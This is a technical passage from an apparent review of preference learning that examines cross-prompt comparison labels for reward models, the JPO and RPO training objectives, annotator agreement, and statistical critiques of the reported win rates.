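The experiments used prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpful answers and one about harmless ones, with about 42,000 training prompts each. The answers came from three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and a fine-tuned version of each. These six models each wrote ten answers per training prompt and 500 per test prompt.

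The share of wrong labels depended on $\beta$ as follows:

| $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, wrong labels | 37% | 33% | 28% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Helpful, wrong labels | 38% | 34% | 30% | 14% | 9% | 5% |

We can use these rates to roughly check whether the normal distribution fits. A normal distribution fitted to the Helpful rate at $\beta = 1$ predicts error rates of 14%, 9% and 5% for the last three columns, which match the rates in the table. On the Harmless data, the prediction is about one percentage point too low in each column, so near-ties are somewhat more common there.

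In the main comparison, the researchers trained each reward model on 40,000 labels with $\beta = 1$. Gemma 2B turned each prompt and answer into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a small reward model, either a three-layer network or a set of decision trees, computed the reward from it. Some reward models used the Bradley-Terry loss. Others were classifiers, which predict from a single prompt-answer pair whether it won its comparison, regardless of what it was compared with.

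For the test, the trained reward model chose one of the 500 answers to each test prompt, and the golden model scored the choice. The researchers did this for three ways of picking the two answers to each training prompt:

| Answers used for each prompt | Effect of cross-prompt pairing |
|---|---|
| Two at random | Better than same-prompt pairing on both datasets, for all six language models |
| Similar: the middle two of ten by golden score | Much better; same-prompt pairing often gave reward models that didn't improve the chosen answers |
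| Diversified: the best and worst of ten | Little difference |

Cross-prompt pairing helped most when the two responses in same-prompt pairs had the closest rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton also found an advantage for cross-prompt pairs on two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

Similar pairs gave the most striking result. With $\beta = 1$ and normally distributed rewards, only about 55% of the same-prompt labels would be correct, so it's no surprise that the models learned little from them. When the researchers paired the same middling answers across prompts, most of the reward difference must have come from the prompts' average rewards. Yet the models trained on these labels got better at choosing between answers to the same prompt. Some of what distinguishes high-scoring prompt-answer pairs from low-scoring ones must therefore also distinguish good answers to a prompt from bad ones.

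Sun, Shen and Ton also report that random same-prompt pairs had average reward differences similar to those of the middle two answers, and conclude that real datasets probably suffer from the same lack of variety. The two averages can be only loosely similar. If answers are sampled independently, the average difference between the middle two of ten is at most half the average difference between two random ones, whatever the distribution of rewards, and less than a quarter for a normal distribution. Ordinary preference data may well contain many near-ties, but pairs made from the middle two answers exaggerate the problem.

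The results with diversified pairs suggest that developers could get much of the benefit of cross-prompt labels without collecting them, by making the two answers to each prompt more different. Sun, Shen and Ton note that choosing the best and worst answers requires already having a reward model. A developer without one could still take the two answers from language models of different ability.

### An annotator with arbitrary prompt offsets

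Reward models are usually trained on same-prompt pairs. If the golden models were too, their training left their prompt offsets undetermined. These offsets cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but they affect cross-prompt labels. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value, which is how a golden model's scores are used when it labels cross-prompt pairs.

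This also undermines label accuracy as a measure. Adding a random number to each prompt's offset would not make the golden model better at judging answers, but it would make its cross-prompt labels more accurate by the theorem's measure, which is agreement with the altered scores. If the random numbers raise the variance of the difference from 1 to 10, accuracy rises from 67.5% to 84.3%. With even larger random numbers, nearly every label would count as correct, and almost none would depend on the answers.

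The trained reward models improved, so the golden models' offsets can't have been pure noise. A network computes the offset and the margins with the same layers, so a feature that raises the score of one answer over another, such as politeness, can also raise the scores of all answers to prompts that tend to get polite replies. Another network can learn this relationship from cross-prompt labels. The experiments therefore show that such labels are an efficient way to copy a neural reward model. Human judgments across prompts might not have this structure.

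One could test how much the result depends on the offsets by subtracting from each golden score the average score of the ten answers to that prompt before labelling cross-prompt pairs. If cross-prompt pairing still did better, the offsets would not be the reason. The test would need little compute, since Sun, Shen and Ton report that training and testing one reward model takes less than 30 minutes on a single CPU core once the embeddings exist.

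### How much a label teaches

A correct label teaches a model very little when the winning answer was easy to predict. Fisher information measures how much information an observation provides about an unknown quantity. The more Fisher information the labels contain in total, the more precisely the quantity can be estimated.

To calculate it for one comparison, let $d$ be the reward difference, $p = \sigma(d)$ the probability that the annotator prefers the first side, and $h$ the label, which is 1 if the annotator does and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is $h\log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $h - p$. The Fisher information is the variance of this derivative:

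$$I(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[(h-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)$$

It is highest, at 0.25, when the annotator is equally likely to choose either side, and falls towards zero as the choice becomes obvious.

Usually, though, we want to learn how much some feature of the text matters, because that carries over to new answers. If the two sides differ by $f$ in a feature with weight $w$, then $d = wf$, and the information about $w$ is $f^2p(1-p)$. With $w = 1$:

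| Difference in the feature | Correct labels | Information about the difference | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 |

Comparing two identical answers can't show how much the feature matters. Very different answers don't help much either, since almost any positive weight would predict the same label. The most informative pairs are those that annotators label correctly about 92% of the time. Pairs whose answers differ more have more accurate labels but are less informative. In the experiments, average accuracy on random same-prompt pairs was only about 70%, so larger differences could still help.

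Sun, Shen and Ton also conclude from their own theory that annotators should compare pairs "relatively close in reward". Their bound on how precisely a reward model learns a reward difference contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, which is about 5 for a difference of 1 and 57 for a difference of 4. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with recommending cross-prompt pairs because those pairs are further apart in reward.

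#### Larger differences between prompts

The two sources of larger differences also differ in how they affect what a reward model can learn from the labels. In the earlier example, prompt averages vary as much as the answers do. Suppose a single feature with weight 1 determines how good an answer is for its prompt. The feature varies just as much in same-prompt pairs as in cross-prompt pairs, so the higher accuracy comes entirely from the prompt averages. The table shows how much information a cross-prompt label provides about the feature's weight, relative to a same-prompt label.

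| Correct labels, same-prompt | Correct labels, cross-prompt | Information, prompt averages known | Information, prompt averages unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5% | 72.5% | 2% less | 16% less |
| 77.8% | 82.8% | 25% more | 15% less |

If the reward model can't predict the prompt averages, they act as extra noise, and the model learns less from cross-prompt labels than from same-prompt labels, even though more of the cross-prompt labels are correct. If the averages are already known, the model can learn more from cross-prompt labels, because a higher prompt average can offset a worse answer and make the choice closer. For example, two answers to the same prompt with a feature difference of 4 are easy to choose between. If the worse answer instead belongs to a prompt whose average is 4 higher, either answer is equally likely to be chosen, and the label gives 14 times as much information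 about the feature's weight. A real reward model falls between these two cases because it has to learn the prompt averages from the same labels.

The example with factual questions is more favourable to cross-prompt labels. All its prompts have the same average, and the benefit comes from pairing fewer near-identical answers. Under the same assumptions, a cross-prompt label gives about 22% more information than a same-prompt label. This fits the experiments, where cross-prompt pairing helped most when the two answers to each prompt were close in quality.

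### Choosing which pairs to label

If some pairs teach more than others, a developer can look for those pairs and pay annotators to label only them. The same three researchers tested several ways to do this in *Reviving The Classics*, again with golden reward models as annotators. Their preferred method, D-optimality, comes from the statistics of experimental design. It extends the calculation above to many features at once. If $\phi$ stands for the features of a prompt-answer pair, the information in a batch of comparisons is the matrix

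$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})^\top$$

The features are the outputs of the reward model's last hidden layer, and $p_i$ is the model's current prediction for comparison $i$. D-optimality selects the batch whose matrix has the largest determinant, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about all the weights.

Suppose there are two features, each with weight 1, and we have already chosen a pair that differs by 1 in the first. Adding another pair that differs only in the first gives a determinant of 0, because we would still know nothing about the second feature. Adding a pair that differs only in the second gives 0.039 if the difference is 1, 0.083 if it is 2, and 0.017 if it is 6. The method therefore favours varied pairs with moderate reward differences.

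Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so the researchers calculate how much each pair affects the determinant for the whole candidate pool and select the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it could select several pairs that provide the same information, because it scores each pair against the pool and not against the other selected pairs.

#### D-optimality against other strategies

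Each round of the experiment began with 500 random prompts and ten answers to each. These answers form 22,500 possible same-prompt pairs and about 12.5 million cross-prompt pairs. The researchers drew 20,000 candidate pairs, used a selection method to choose between 125 and 1,000 of them for labelling, retrained the reward model and started the next round. They measured how well the reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

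They compared eight methods on the Helpful and Harmless data with answers from three language models. D-optimality, and a variant that takes earlier labels into account, gave the best and most stable results. Both beat a method that always chooses the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference. A developer who wanted the most accurate labels would choose pairs this way, so the method's weaker results are further evidence that pairs should not be chosen to maximize label accuracy.

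When the researchers let the methods choose from cross-prompt pairs, all eight generally needed fewer labels to reach the same performance. Entropy sampling, which picks the pairs with the most uncertain predicted outcomes, improved the most. The formula for the information about a weight suggests why. Answers to the same prompt with nearly equal rewards are often similar in other ways too, so comparing them gives little information, whereas answers to different prompts can have equal rewards and very different features, which makes the label both uncertain and informative. On this explanation, cross-prompt pairs help because they offer a wider choice of pairs with nearly equal rewards, while in the label-accuracy theorem their advantage is that fewer of them have nearly equal rewards.

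#### Whether a common scale exists

These experiments have the same weakness as the earlier ones, since a golden model scores every prompt-answer pair on one numerical scale. In an appendix, the researchers argue that cross-prompt annotation is possible with people if their comparisons rest on a single reward function, which gives every prompt-answer pair a value comparable with any other. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should then barely change the rewards of its answers, and labels for one wording would help with the other.

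The researchers also acknowledge that the reward might change abruptly from one prompt to the next, in which case a reward function learnt on some prompts would be of little use on others. In the dinner example, the single word "vegetarian" made roast chicken a bad answer. They expect cross-prompt labels to help if rewards mostly vary smoothly between related prompts, but neither paper tests this with human annotators.

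## People's judgments of answers to different instructions

Sun, Shen and Ton assumed that annotators are as good at comparing answers to different prompts as answers to the same prompt. Bansal and colleagues' work on Joint Preference Optimization (JPO) provides some human evidence on this, because they collected both kinds of judgment on the same material. They also trained a language model on cross-prompt labels, but those labels came from GPT-3.5, not from people.

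### Collecting both kinds of label

The researchers used two public datasets, one of Reddit posts with two summaries each and one of requests to an AI assistant with two replies each. Removing repeated instructions left 11,800 posts and 12,800 requests. For the same-prompt labels, an annotator compared the two answers to one instruction. For the cross-prompt labels, the researchers picked one answer to each instruction at random and matched it with an answer to another instruction. This gave equal numbers of both kinds of comparison.

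Bansal and colleagues could have made far more cross-prompt pairs, since 11,800 posts with one summary each can form about 70 million pairs. Cross-prompt comparisons also need only one answer per instruction, which they see as an advantage for languages with few speakers, where second answers are hard to collect.

GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled about 50,000 comparisons for $100. The researchers asked it to choose the response that better answered the instruction it was written for, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed.

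They also paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $720 for 2,000 comparisons under the same guidelines. Two people judged each comparison and could rate the two sides as equal. Most of these workers lived in the United States or Canada.

### Agreement across prompts

| Dataset | Comparison | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Same-prompt | 69% | 63% |
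| Summaries | Cross-prompt | 62% | 60% |
| Dialogue | Same-prompt | 70.1% | 72% |
| Dialogue | Cross-prompt | 68.8% | 71% |

People agreed with each other in 65.4% of cross-prompt comparisons on average, compared with 69.6% of same-prompt ones. (The paper's text gives 68% for cross-prompt comparisons, which doesn't match its table.) If each row contains 500 comparisons, the 7-point drop on summaries is a little over two standard errors, while the drop on dialogue is well within sampling error.

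Agreement was lower on cross-prompt pairs in all four cases, although the theorem of Sun, Shen and Ton suggests it should be higher, because the answers in these pairs should be further apart in reward. Perhaps the answers weren't much further apart, or people were so much worse at judging these pairs that this outweighed the larger difference in reward. The second explanation is plausible for summaries, because the annotator has to read two Reddit posts instead of one.

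Even judgments of answers to the same prompt vary considerably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 same-prompt judgments after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases. In *TaP* (2025), where annotators compared answers from two language models, agreement between them approached 80%. These tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but cross-prompt agreement of 62% to 69% is near the lower end of what researchers find for ordinary preference data.

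Another way to compare answers across prompts is to have people rate each answer separately and then compare the ratings. Bansal and colleagues object that ratings can contradict direct comparisons, and that two answers with the same rating yield no preference.

### Decisive judgments and reversals

Same-prompt labels don't show which of two answers to different prompts annotators would prefer if both answers won or both lost in their own pairs. Annotators preferred one of the two answers in 71% of such cases on average. The rate ranged from 63.7% for GPT-3.5 on summaries to 77.9% for people on dialogue.

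In one example, an annotator had rejected two answers, each in its own record. The first suggested a bath for a scratching dog, and the second declined to give a chili recipe. When the two were compared with each other, the bath suggestion won because it at least answered its question.

A judgment counts as decisive for people if they didn't choose "equal", and for GPT-3.5 if it made the same choice with the answers in both orders, which a model choosing at random would do half the time. Decisive judgments are therefore not necessarily reliable. The dataset sizes imply that GPT-3.5 was decisive more often on cross-prompt than on same-prompt comparisons of summaries (about 65% versus 61%), but less often on dialogue (66% versus 73%).

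The researchers also looked at pairs in which one answer had won in its own record and the other had lost in its own. On average, annotators preferred the earlier winner in 52% of these comparisons and the earlier loser in 19%, and called the rest ties. Bansal and colleagues were surprised that the earlier winner did not win in the other 48%, and concluded that preferences depend on the context of the comparison.

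But one would expect many such reversals even if every answer had a fixed reward and annotators made no mistakes. Suppose two prompts have two answers each, and all four rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. The better answer to the first prompt loses to the worse answer to the second only if both answers to the first are worse than both answers to the second, which happens one time in six (17%). If the prompts' average rewards also vary as much as the answers to a single prompt, and both follow normal distributions, the figure rises to 27%. In the experiment, the earlier loser won 19 of every 71 decisive comparisons, which is also 27%. Annotator errors would add further reversals, so preferences need not depend on context to produce these results.

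Annotators' explanations about one answer are better evidence for context effects. Asked how to use garlic in cooking, the assistant had recommended soups, salads, stews and rice. In the same-prompt comparison, an annotator preferred this answer and said it was relevant. In a comparison with an answer about burning paper in a fireplace, an annotator rejected the garlic answer and said it hadn't answered the query and had only given a few facts. The second comparison seems to have changed the annotator's judgment of the garlic answer itself, unless a different person made that comparison.

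### The JPO objective

JPO, as described earlier, is DPO with joint probabilities of prompt and answer. If $(x_w, y_w)$ is the preferred prompt-answer pair and $(x_l, y_l)$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{JPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w,y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w,y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l,y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l,y_l)}\right)\right]$$

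The published formula lacks a minus sign, so minimising it would favour the rejected pair. When $x_w = x_l$, the corrections for the prompts' own probabilities cancel, and the loss is the same as in DPO. They also cancel if training has changed the probabilities of two different prompts by the same factor, and the loss then compares the conditional ratios directly.

Otherwise, the loss also depends on the probability of the prompt. A Reddit post is usually much longer than its summary, so the model can fit some cross-prompt labels by making certain posts more or less likely, without writing better summaries.

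### Results against DPO and KTO

For each dataset, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on example answers and then trained it further with DPO, JPO or KTO. DPO used the same-prompt labels, and JPO used both the same-prompt and cross-prompt labels. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

GPT-3.5 compared the models' answers to 500 unseen instructions with the answers people had preferred in the original datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won, averaged over three settings for the randomness of the model's output. The figures for the three preference methods are also averaged over three training runs.

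| Training | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO | 72.9 | 75.0 |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue. Scores varied a lot between runs. On summaries, DPO scored between 64.8% and 69.4%, and JPO between 68.7% and 75.3%. The first run was the lowest for both methods on both datasets, so runs with the same number probably had something in common, such as a random seed. If so, it is fairer to compare the methods run by run, and JPO scored higher in all six comparisons, by 2.8 to 6.5 points.

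However, GPT-3.5 both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the gains show that JPO improved the model's answers as judged by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's judgments matched people's in only 60% to 72% of comparisons. People didn't judge the trained models' answers, so these results don't establish that people would prefer them.

### New labels or a new objective

Since JPO trained only on same-prompt labels is the same as DPO, the new objective can't make a difference by itself. The ablations vary the labels instead:

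| Labels | Comparisons, summaries | Win rate, summaries | Comparisons, dialogue | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt only (DPO) | 7,200 | 67.7 | 9,400 | 71.7 |
| Cross-prompt only | 7,700 | 71.7 | 8,500 | 69 |
| Half of each | 7,200 | 71.9 | not reported | not reported |
| All of both | 14,900 | 72.9 | 17,900 | 75.0 |

The comparison counts exclude ties. On summaries, replacing half of the same-prompt labels with cross-prompt ones raised the win rate by 4.2 points without enlarging the dataset. Using all the labels added only 1 more point, so most of the gain over DPO on this task came from the kind of comparison rather than the amount of data. In a separate experiment with cross-prompt labels alone, going from 4,000 to 9,000 comparisons changed the win rate by less than one point, which also suggests that the amount of data mattered little.

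On dialogue, the evidence is weaker. In the first version of their paper, Bansal and colleagues report a win rate of 69% for cross-prompt labels alone, 2.7 points below DPO. The published version omits this figure. Combining the two kinds of labels did better than using either alone, but nearly doubled the number of comparisons. JPO made as many passes through its data as DPO, so it also got nearly twice as many updates. Training DPO on a second batch of same-prompt labels would show how much of JPO's 3.3-point gain came from the extra comparisons and updates.

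On summaries, KTO scored 3.7 points above DPO, and Bansal and colleagues describe no additional labels for it. A developer might therefore get most of JPO's gain on summaries by switching from DPO to KTO and keeping the same data. On dialogue, KTO did no better than DPO.

In a further experiment, the researchers applied JPO without collecting new labels. They took 60,000 same-prompt records from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model, and paired the winner of one record with the loser of another, assuming that the winner was better. JPO scored 1.8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of varied instructions, under a metric that corrects for answer length.

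This suggests that the objective can be useful even with crude labels. In the researchers' own annotation study, only 52% of such comparisons favoured the earlier winner. But they tried three learning rates for JPO and seem to have used a published recipe for DPO, which could explain part of such a small difference.

None of these experiments tests whether the joint probabilities are necessary. Testing this would require training on the new cross-prompt labels with conditional probabilities only, ignoring the normalising terms, and comparing the result with JPO.

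### When the instruction decides the comparison

One objection to cross-prompt labels is that an answer may win because its instruction is easy or pleasant. This may have happened in one of the examples, where an annotator preferred a summary of a post about a fiancé who never gives presents to a summary of a post by an atheist attracted to a devout Christian. When each was compared with another summary of the same post, the first had lost and the second had won. The annotator explained that the first gave a fuller picture of the author's feelings. But the post about presents is largely about feeling unvalued, so its summary may have won because of the post.

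Asking which response better answers its own instruction should reduce the problem, but Bansal and colleagues don't measure how much of it remains. They suggest pairing similar instructions.

The results show that the instruction alone doesn't decide which answer wins. If it did, an answer that had won in its own record would beat one that had lost in its own record in only half of the decisive comparisons. On average it won 73% of them, and in the human judgments it won 65% on summaries and 73% on dialogue. The human figures may rest on very few comparisons. The published percentages for dialogue are exactly what 8 wins, 3 losses and 3 ties would give, although larger samples could also produce them.

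JPO might also limit the damage, since in theory it can absorb a preference that raises every answer to an instruction by the same amount. The labels still become noisier, because the instruction sometimes outweighs the quality of the answer. An instruction may also affect some of its answers more than others. For example, an emotional post may help only summaries that convey the emotion.

The bias is hard to measure directly because language models may actually give better answers to easy instructions. Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different versions of a test. In comparative judgment, examiners compare two students' work on different versions and decide which is better, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. *Does comparative judgement of scripts*, published by Cambridge Assessment, reports that different groups of examiners tend to reach similar results.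 But agreement alone can't rule out a bias that all examiners share.

Researchers at Ofqual, England's exam regulator, checked for such a bias in *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025). They used a national test in English and mathematics whose versions share some questions. Thousands of students' results on these questions show how difficult each version is. In 17 exercises, 48 examiners compared work on pairs of versions without common questions. The equivalent marks calculated from their judgments were mostly close to those calculated statistically from the shared questions.

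If the examiners had strongly favoured work on easier versions, the two sets of marks would have diverged. However, they had little difference in difficulty to allow for, because the mathematics versions differed by at most about 4% of the total marks and the English writing tasks were equally difficult.

The earlier studies that the Ofqual researchers review had mixed results. In a 1988 study, examiners who assigned grades directly gave students who took a harder paper lower grades than statistical predictions implied, and students who took an easier paper higher ones. A later study of similar papers used comparisons instead and found no such bias. In another study, comparisons of science tests with largely different content disagreed with the statistics, although the statistical benchmark may have been unreliable.

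These examiners were specialists who knew the tests well, and the tests were usually designed to measure the same skills. Crowdworkers have no comparable training, and two instructions drawn at random from a chatbot dataset can have much less in common. The exam studies therefore support comparing answers across prompts mainly when the instructions are similar, as Bansal and colleagues suggest.

Researchers could directly test how instructions affect people's judgments of language models' answers by using problems with checkable answers. They could set the same calculation in a pleasant story and in a dull one, then ask people which of two correct solutions better answers its own instruction. If the solutions were otherwise alike, a consistent preference for those set in pleasant stories would measure the effect of the instruction.

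## Contrasting answers across similar prompts without new labels

In one of their JPO experiments, Bansal and colleagues paired preferred answers from some records with rejected answers from others, without asking anyone to compare them. *Relative Preference Optimization* (RPO), a method from early 2024 by Yin, Wang and colleagues, relies on such cross-prompt comparisons throughout. It keeps DPO's data and log-probability ratios but compares every preferred answer in a training batch with every rejected one, giving a comparison more weight when the two prompts are more similar.

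*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* and *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) introduce unrelated methods that are both abbreviated RPO, so a good result for "RPO" in a later paper may refer to either one.

### The contrast matrix and its weights

For a batch of $M$ records, the comparisons form a matrix with one row for each preferred answer and one column for each rejected answer. DPO uses only the diagonal, which holds the same-prompt comparisons. A batch of 8 records has 8 of these and 56 cross-prompt comparisons. The method still works when the preferred and rejected answers come from separate prompts and there are no same-prompt comparisons.

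Write $h(x,y)$ for DPO's log-probability ratio including the factor $\beta$. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{RPO}} = -\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\sigma\Big(\omega_{ij}\big[h(x_i,y_{w,i}) - h(x_j,y_{l,j})\big]\Big)$$

A small language model turns each prompt into an embedding, and the distance $d_{ij}$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The weights are

$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-d_{ik}/\tau)}$$

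so each row adds up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A very low temperature leaves only the diagonal, and a very high one makes all weights equal.

Take a batch with the prompts "suggest a dinner for tonight", "what should I cook tonight?" and "explain how to fill in a tax form". Suppose the first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with the third. With $\tau = 0.5$, the unnormalised weights are 1 for identical prompts, $e^{-0.2} = 0.819$ for the paraphrases and $e^{-1.8} = 0.165$ for unrelated prompts. Dividing by the row totals gives:

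| Preferred answer to | Rejected answer to "suggest a dinner" | Rejected answer to "what should I cook" | Rejected answer to "tax form" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suggest a dinner" | 0.504 | 0.413 | 0.083 |
| "What should I cook" | 0.413 | 0.504 | 0.083 |
| "Tax form" | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.752 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.25 changes the first row to 0.589, 0.395 and 0.016. Raising it to 5 gives 0.355, 0.348 and 0.297.

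### A label that no annotator gave

RPO treats an answer preferred for one prompt as better than an answer rejected for another, although each record shows only that its winner beat its own loser. For example, both answers to "suggest a dinner" might be poor, the winner being a dish name without a recipe, while both answers to "what should I cook" are good recipes, one slightly clearer. With invented rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for the poor answers and 3 and 2.5 for the good ones, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that only 12% of annotators would choose the dish name over the rejected recipe, but RPO trains on that comparison as if the dish name had won.

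Suppose the model's scores already equal these rewards. The false comparison still lowers the rejected recipe's score, with a gradient of 0.29, compared with 0.22 from the recipe's own record. Similarity weighting helps when the prompts are unrelated. If this strong but rejected answer had been to the tax question instead, the gradient would fall to 0.05. But the weights depend only on the prompts, so two paraphrases get a high weight however much their answers differ in quality.

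Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate reversals, 27% of labels are false when prompts are paired at random and 17% are false when the prompts are perfect paraphrases, even if annotators make no mistakes in their own records. Similarity weighting can therefore lower the share of false labels to 17% at best.

The errors are less harmful than these rates suggest because RPO never reverses a human label. Every comparison raises an answer that was preferred in its own record and lowers one that was rejected in its own. At the first training step, with uniform weights, RPO pushes every answer up or down just as DPO does, apart from a constant factor. Later, the push on the rejected recipe fades in DPO once the model has learnt that record, but in RPO the comparison with the dish name keeps pushing the recipe down.

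RPO also drops the leftover normalising term, and Yin and colleagues list the assumption that it is constant among the method's limitations.

#### When a rejected answer suits the other prompt

Yin and colleagues motivate RPO with the prompts "Explain the concept of photosynthesis" and "Describe the importance of sunlight in plant growth". They write that RPO treats an answer rejected for the second prompt as less suitable for the first as well. The loss scores each answer only under its own prompt, so any such effect has to come indirectly, through the model parameters shared across prompts.

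It would also sometimes be a mistake, because a rejected answer may be exactly right for a closely related prompt, as Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*. For example, an answer with three bullet points fails a request for two but satisfies a request for three, and an embedding model would probably rate those requests as nearly identical.

They propose adding a second record in which the failed answer wins under a prompt that it fits. They trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on 1,443 ordinary records and 282 of these reversed ones, which a language model had written and checked. On held-out cases, the model ranked the failed answer first under its fitting prompt 62.3% of the time, up from 6.8%. On a test of multilingual, multi-turn conversations, it scored 79.2, compared with 76.4 after DPO on the ordinary records alone and 77.8 before training. Rejecting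 such answers without showing where they would be right thus seems to hurt performance somewhat, though the experiment didn't include RPO.

### Win rates against DPO and KTO

Yin and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B on Anthropic's 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAI's summaries of forum posts. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 256 test prompts with the answers people had preferred in the dataset. They also tested the dialogue-trained Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. All figures are win rates in percent.

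| Training | Dialogue, LLaMA2-7B | Dialogue, LLaMA2-13B | Dialogue, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.67 | 63.28 | 72.26 | 48.83 | 30.84 |
| KTO | 67.78 | 71.48 | 61.13 | 39.45 | 15.06 |
| RPO, unpaired | 61.33 | 70.31 | 75.00 | 50.39 | 31.24 |
| RPO, paired | 68.75 | 72.66 | 78.52 | 50.00 | 38.88 |

Supervised fine-tuning, PPO and IPO (a variant of DPO meant to reduce overfitting) all scored below DPO in every column. For the unpaired version, the researchers split every record and shuffled the halves, so a preferred answer was rarely paired with the rejected answer from the same record.

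Paired RPO beat DPO in all five comparisons. But with 256 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 4 points if we treat the tests as independent. The 6.3-point lead for Mistral on dialogue amounts to 16 prompts, and the lead on summaries to three. On the two LLaMA models, RPO was only about one point ahead of KTO, which doesn't compare pairs. The 8-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 is statistically clearer, but the scores appear to be plain win rates, which longer answers can inflate.

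RPO's lead over DPO on dialogue also depended on the sampling temperature (unrelated to $\tau$). The main results use a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most probable next word. At 0.3, the lead shrank to 1.8 points, and at 0.7 it was 2.7.

### Similar prompts or a different loss

The most informative ablation varies the weights while keeping Mistral-7B and the dialogue data the same:

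| Training | Weight on each winner's own loser | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | all | 72.26 |
| Uniform weights | one eighth in a batch of eight | 68.36 |
| Diagonal emphasis | 0.8, with the rest spread evenly | 69.92 |
| Similarity weights, paired, $\tau = 0.5$ | depends on the batch | 78.52 |
| Similarity weights, unpaired, $\tau = 0.75$ | usually none | 75.00 |

Adding cross-prompt comparisons improved DPO when they were weighted by prompt similarity, but made it slightly worse when they were weighted uniformly. Yin and colleagues conclude that comparisons between closely related prompts are very valuable. The 10-point gap between the two weightings is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably not just sampling error in the test.

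Yet similar prompts must have been scarce. The method compares prompts only within the batch of eight records on each GPU, and eight dialogues drawn at random from 170,000 would rarely include two paraphrases. If the other seven prompts all have a similarity of 0.1 with the first, the winner's own loser gets a weight of 0.46, and the seven unrelated losers share the remaining 0.54. Most of the weight then goes to comparisons between unrelated prompts, which the method is supposed to suppress.

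The unpaired result raises the same doubt. When all prompts in a batch are unrelated, the similarity weights are close to one eighth each, so the loss is nearly the same as with uniform weights. Yet the unpaired run scored 6.6 points higher than the uniform one, a gap slightly larger than paired RPO's lead over DPO. Either modest differences in similarity have a large effect, or scores vary by several points between training runs. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would help show which.

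The quality of the similarity measure made little difference. With LLaMA2-7B, three embedding models, each tested at three temperatures, gave win rates from 65.2% to 68.8%. All were above DPO's 63.7%, but no embedding model was clearly better than the others. Embedding the answers as well as the prompts raised Mistral's win rate on dialogue by 2.3 points but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.4.

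#### A smaller effective beta

RPO changes the effective $\beta$ as well as the choice of comparisons, because its weight is inside the logistic function and so multiplies $\beta$. A same-prompt comparison with a weight of 0.46 and $\beta = 0.1$ has the same form as DPO with $\beta = 0.046$, which penalises departures from the reference model less. DPO is sensitive to $\beta$, with a win rate of 72.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, 64.9% at 0.5 and 58.6% at 0.8.

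RPO beat DPO at all three nominal values of $\beta$, but RPO's effective $\beta$ is lower than DPO's at the same nominal value. At a nominal $\beta$ of 0.5, RPO scored 68.4%, with an effective value of about 0.23 on the diagonal. Linear interpolation between DPO's results would put DPO at about 70% at 0.23, so the lower effective $\beta$ could explain RPO's lead at 0.5. Testing whether it also explains the main result would require running DPO at a $\beta$ of around 0.05.

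The batch-size experiment has the same problem. RPO's win rate rose from 71.5% with two records per GPU to 78.5% with eight, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the larger choice of comparisons. But under the similarity assumed above, the larger batch also lowers the weight on the diagonal from 0.86 to 0.46. Shuffling the off-diagonal weights within each row would separate the two explanations, because it would remove only their link to similarity and leave the effective $\beta$ of the same-prompt comparisons unchanged.

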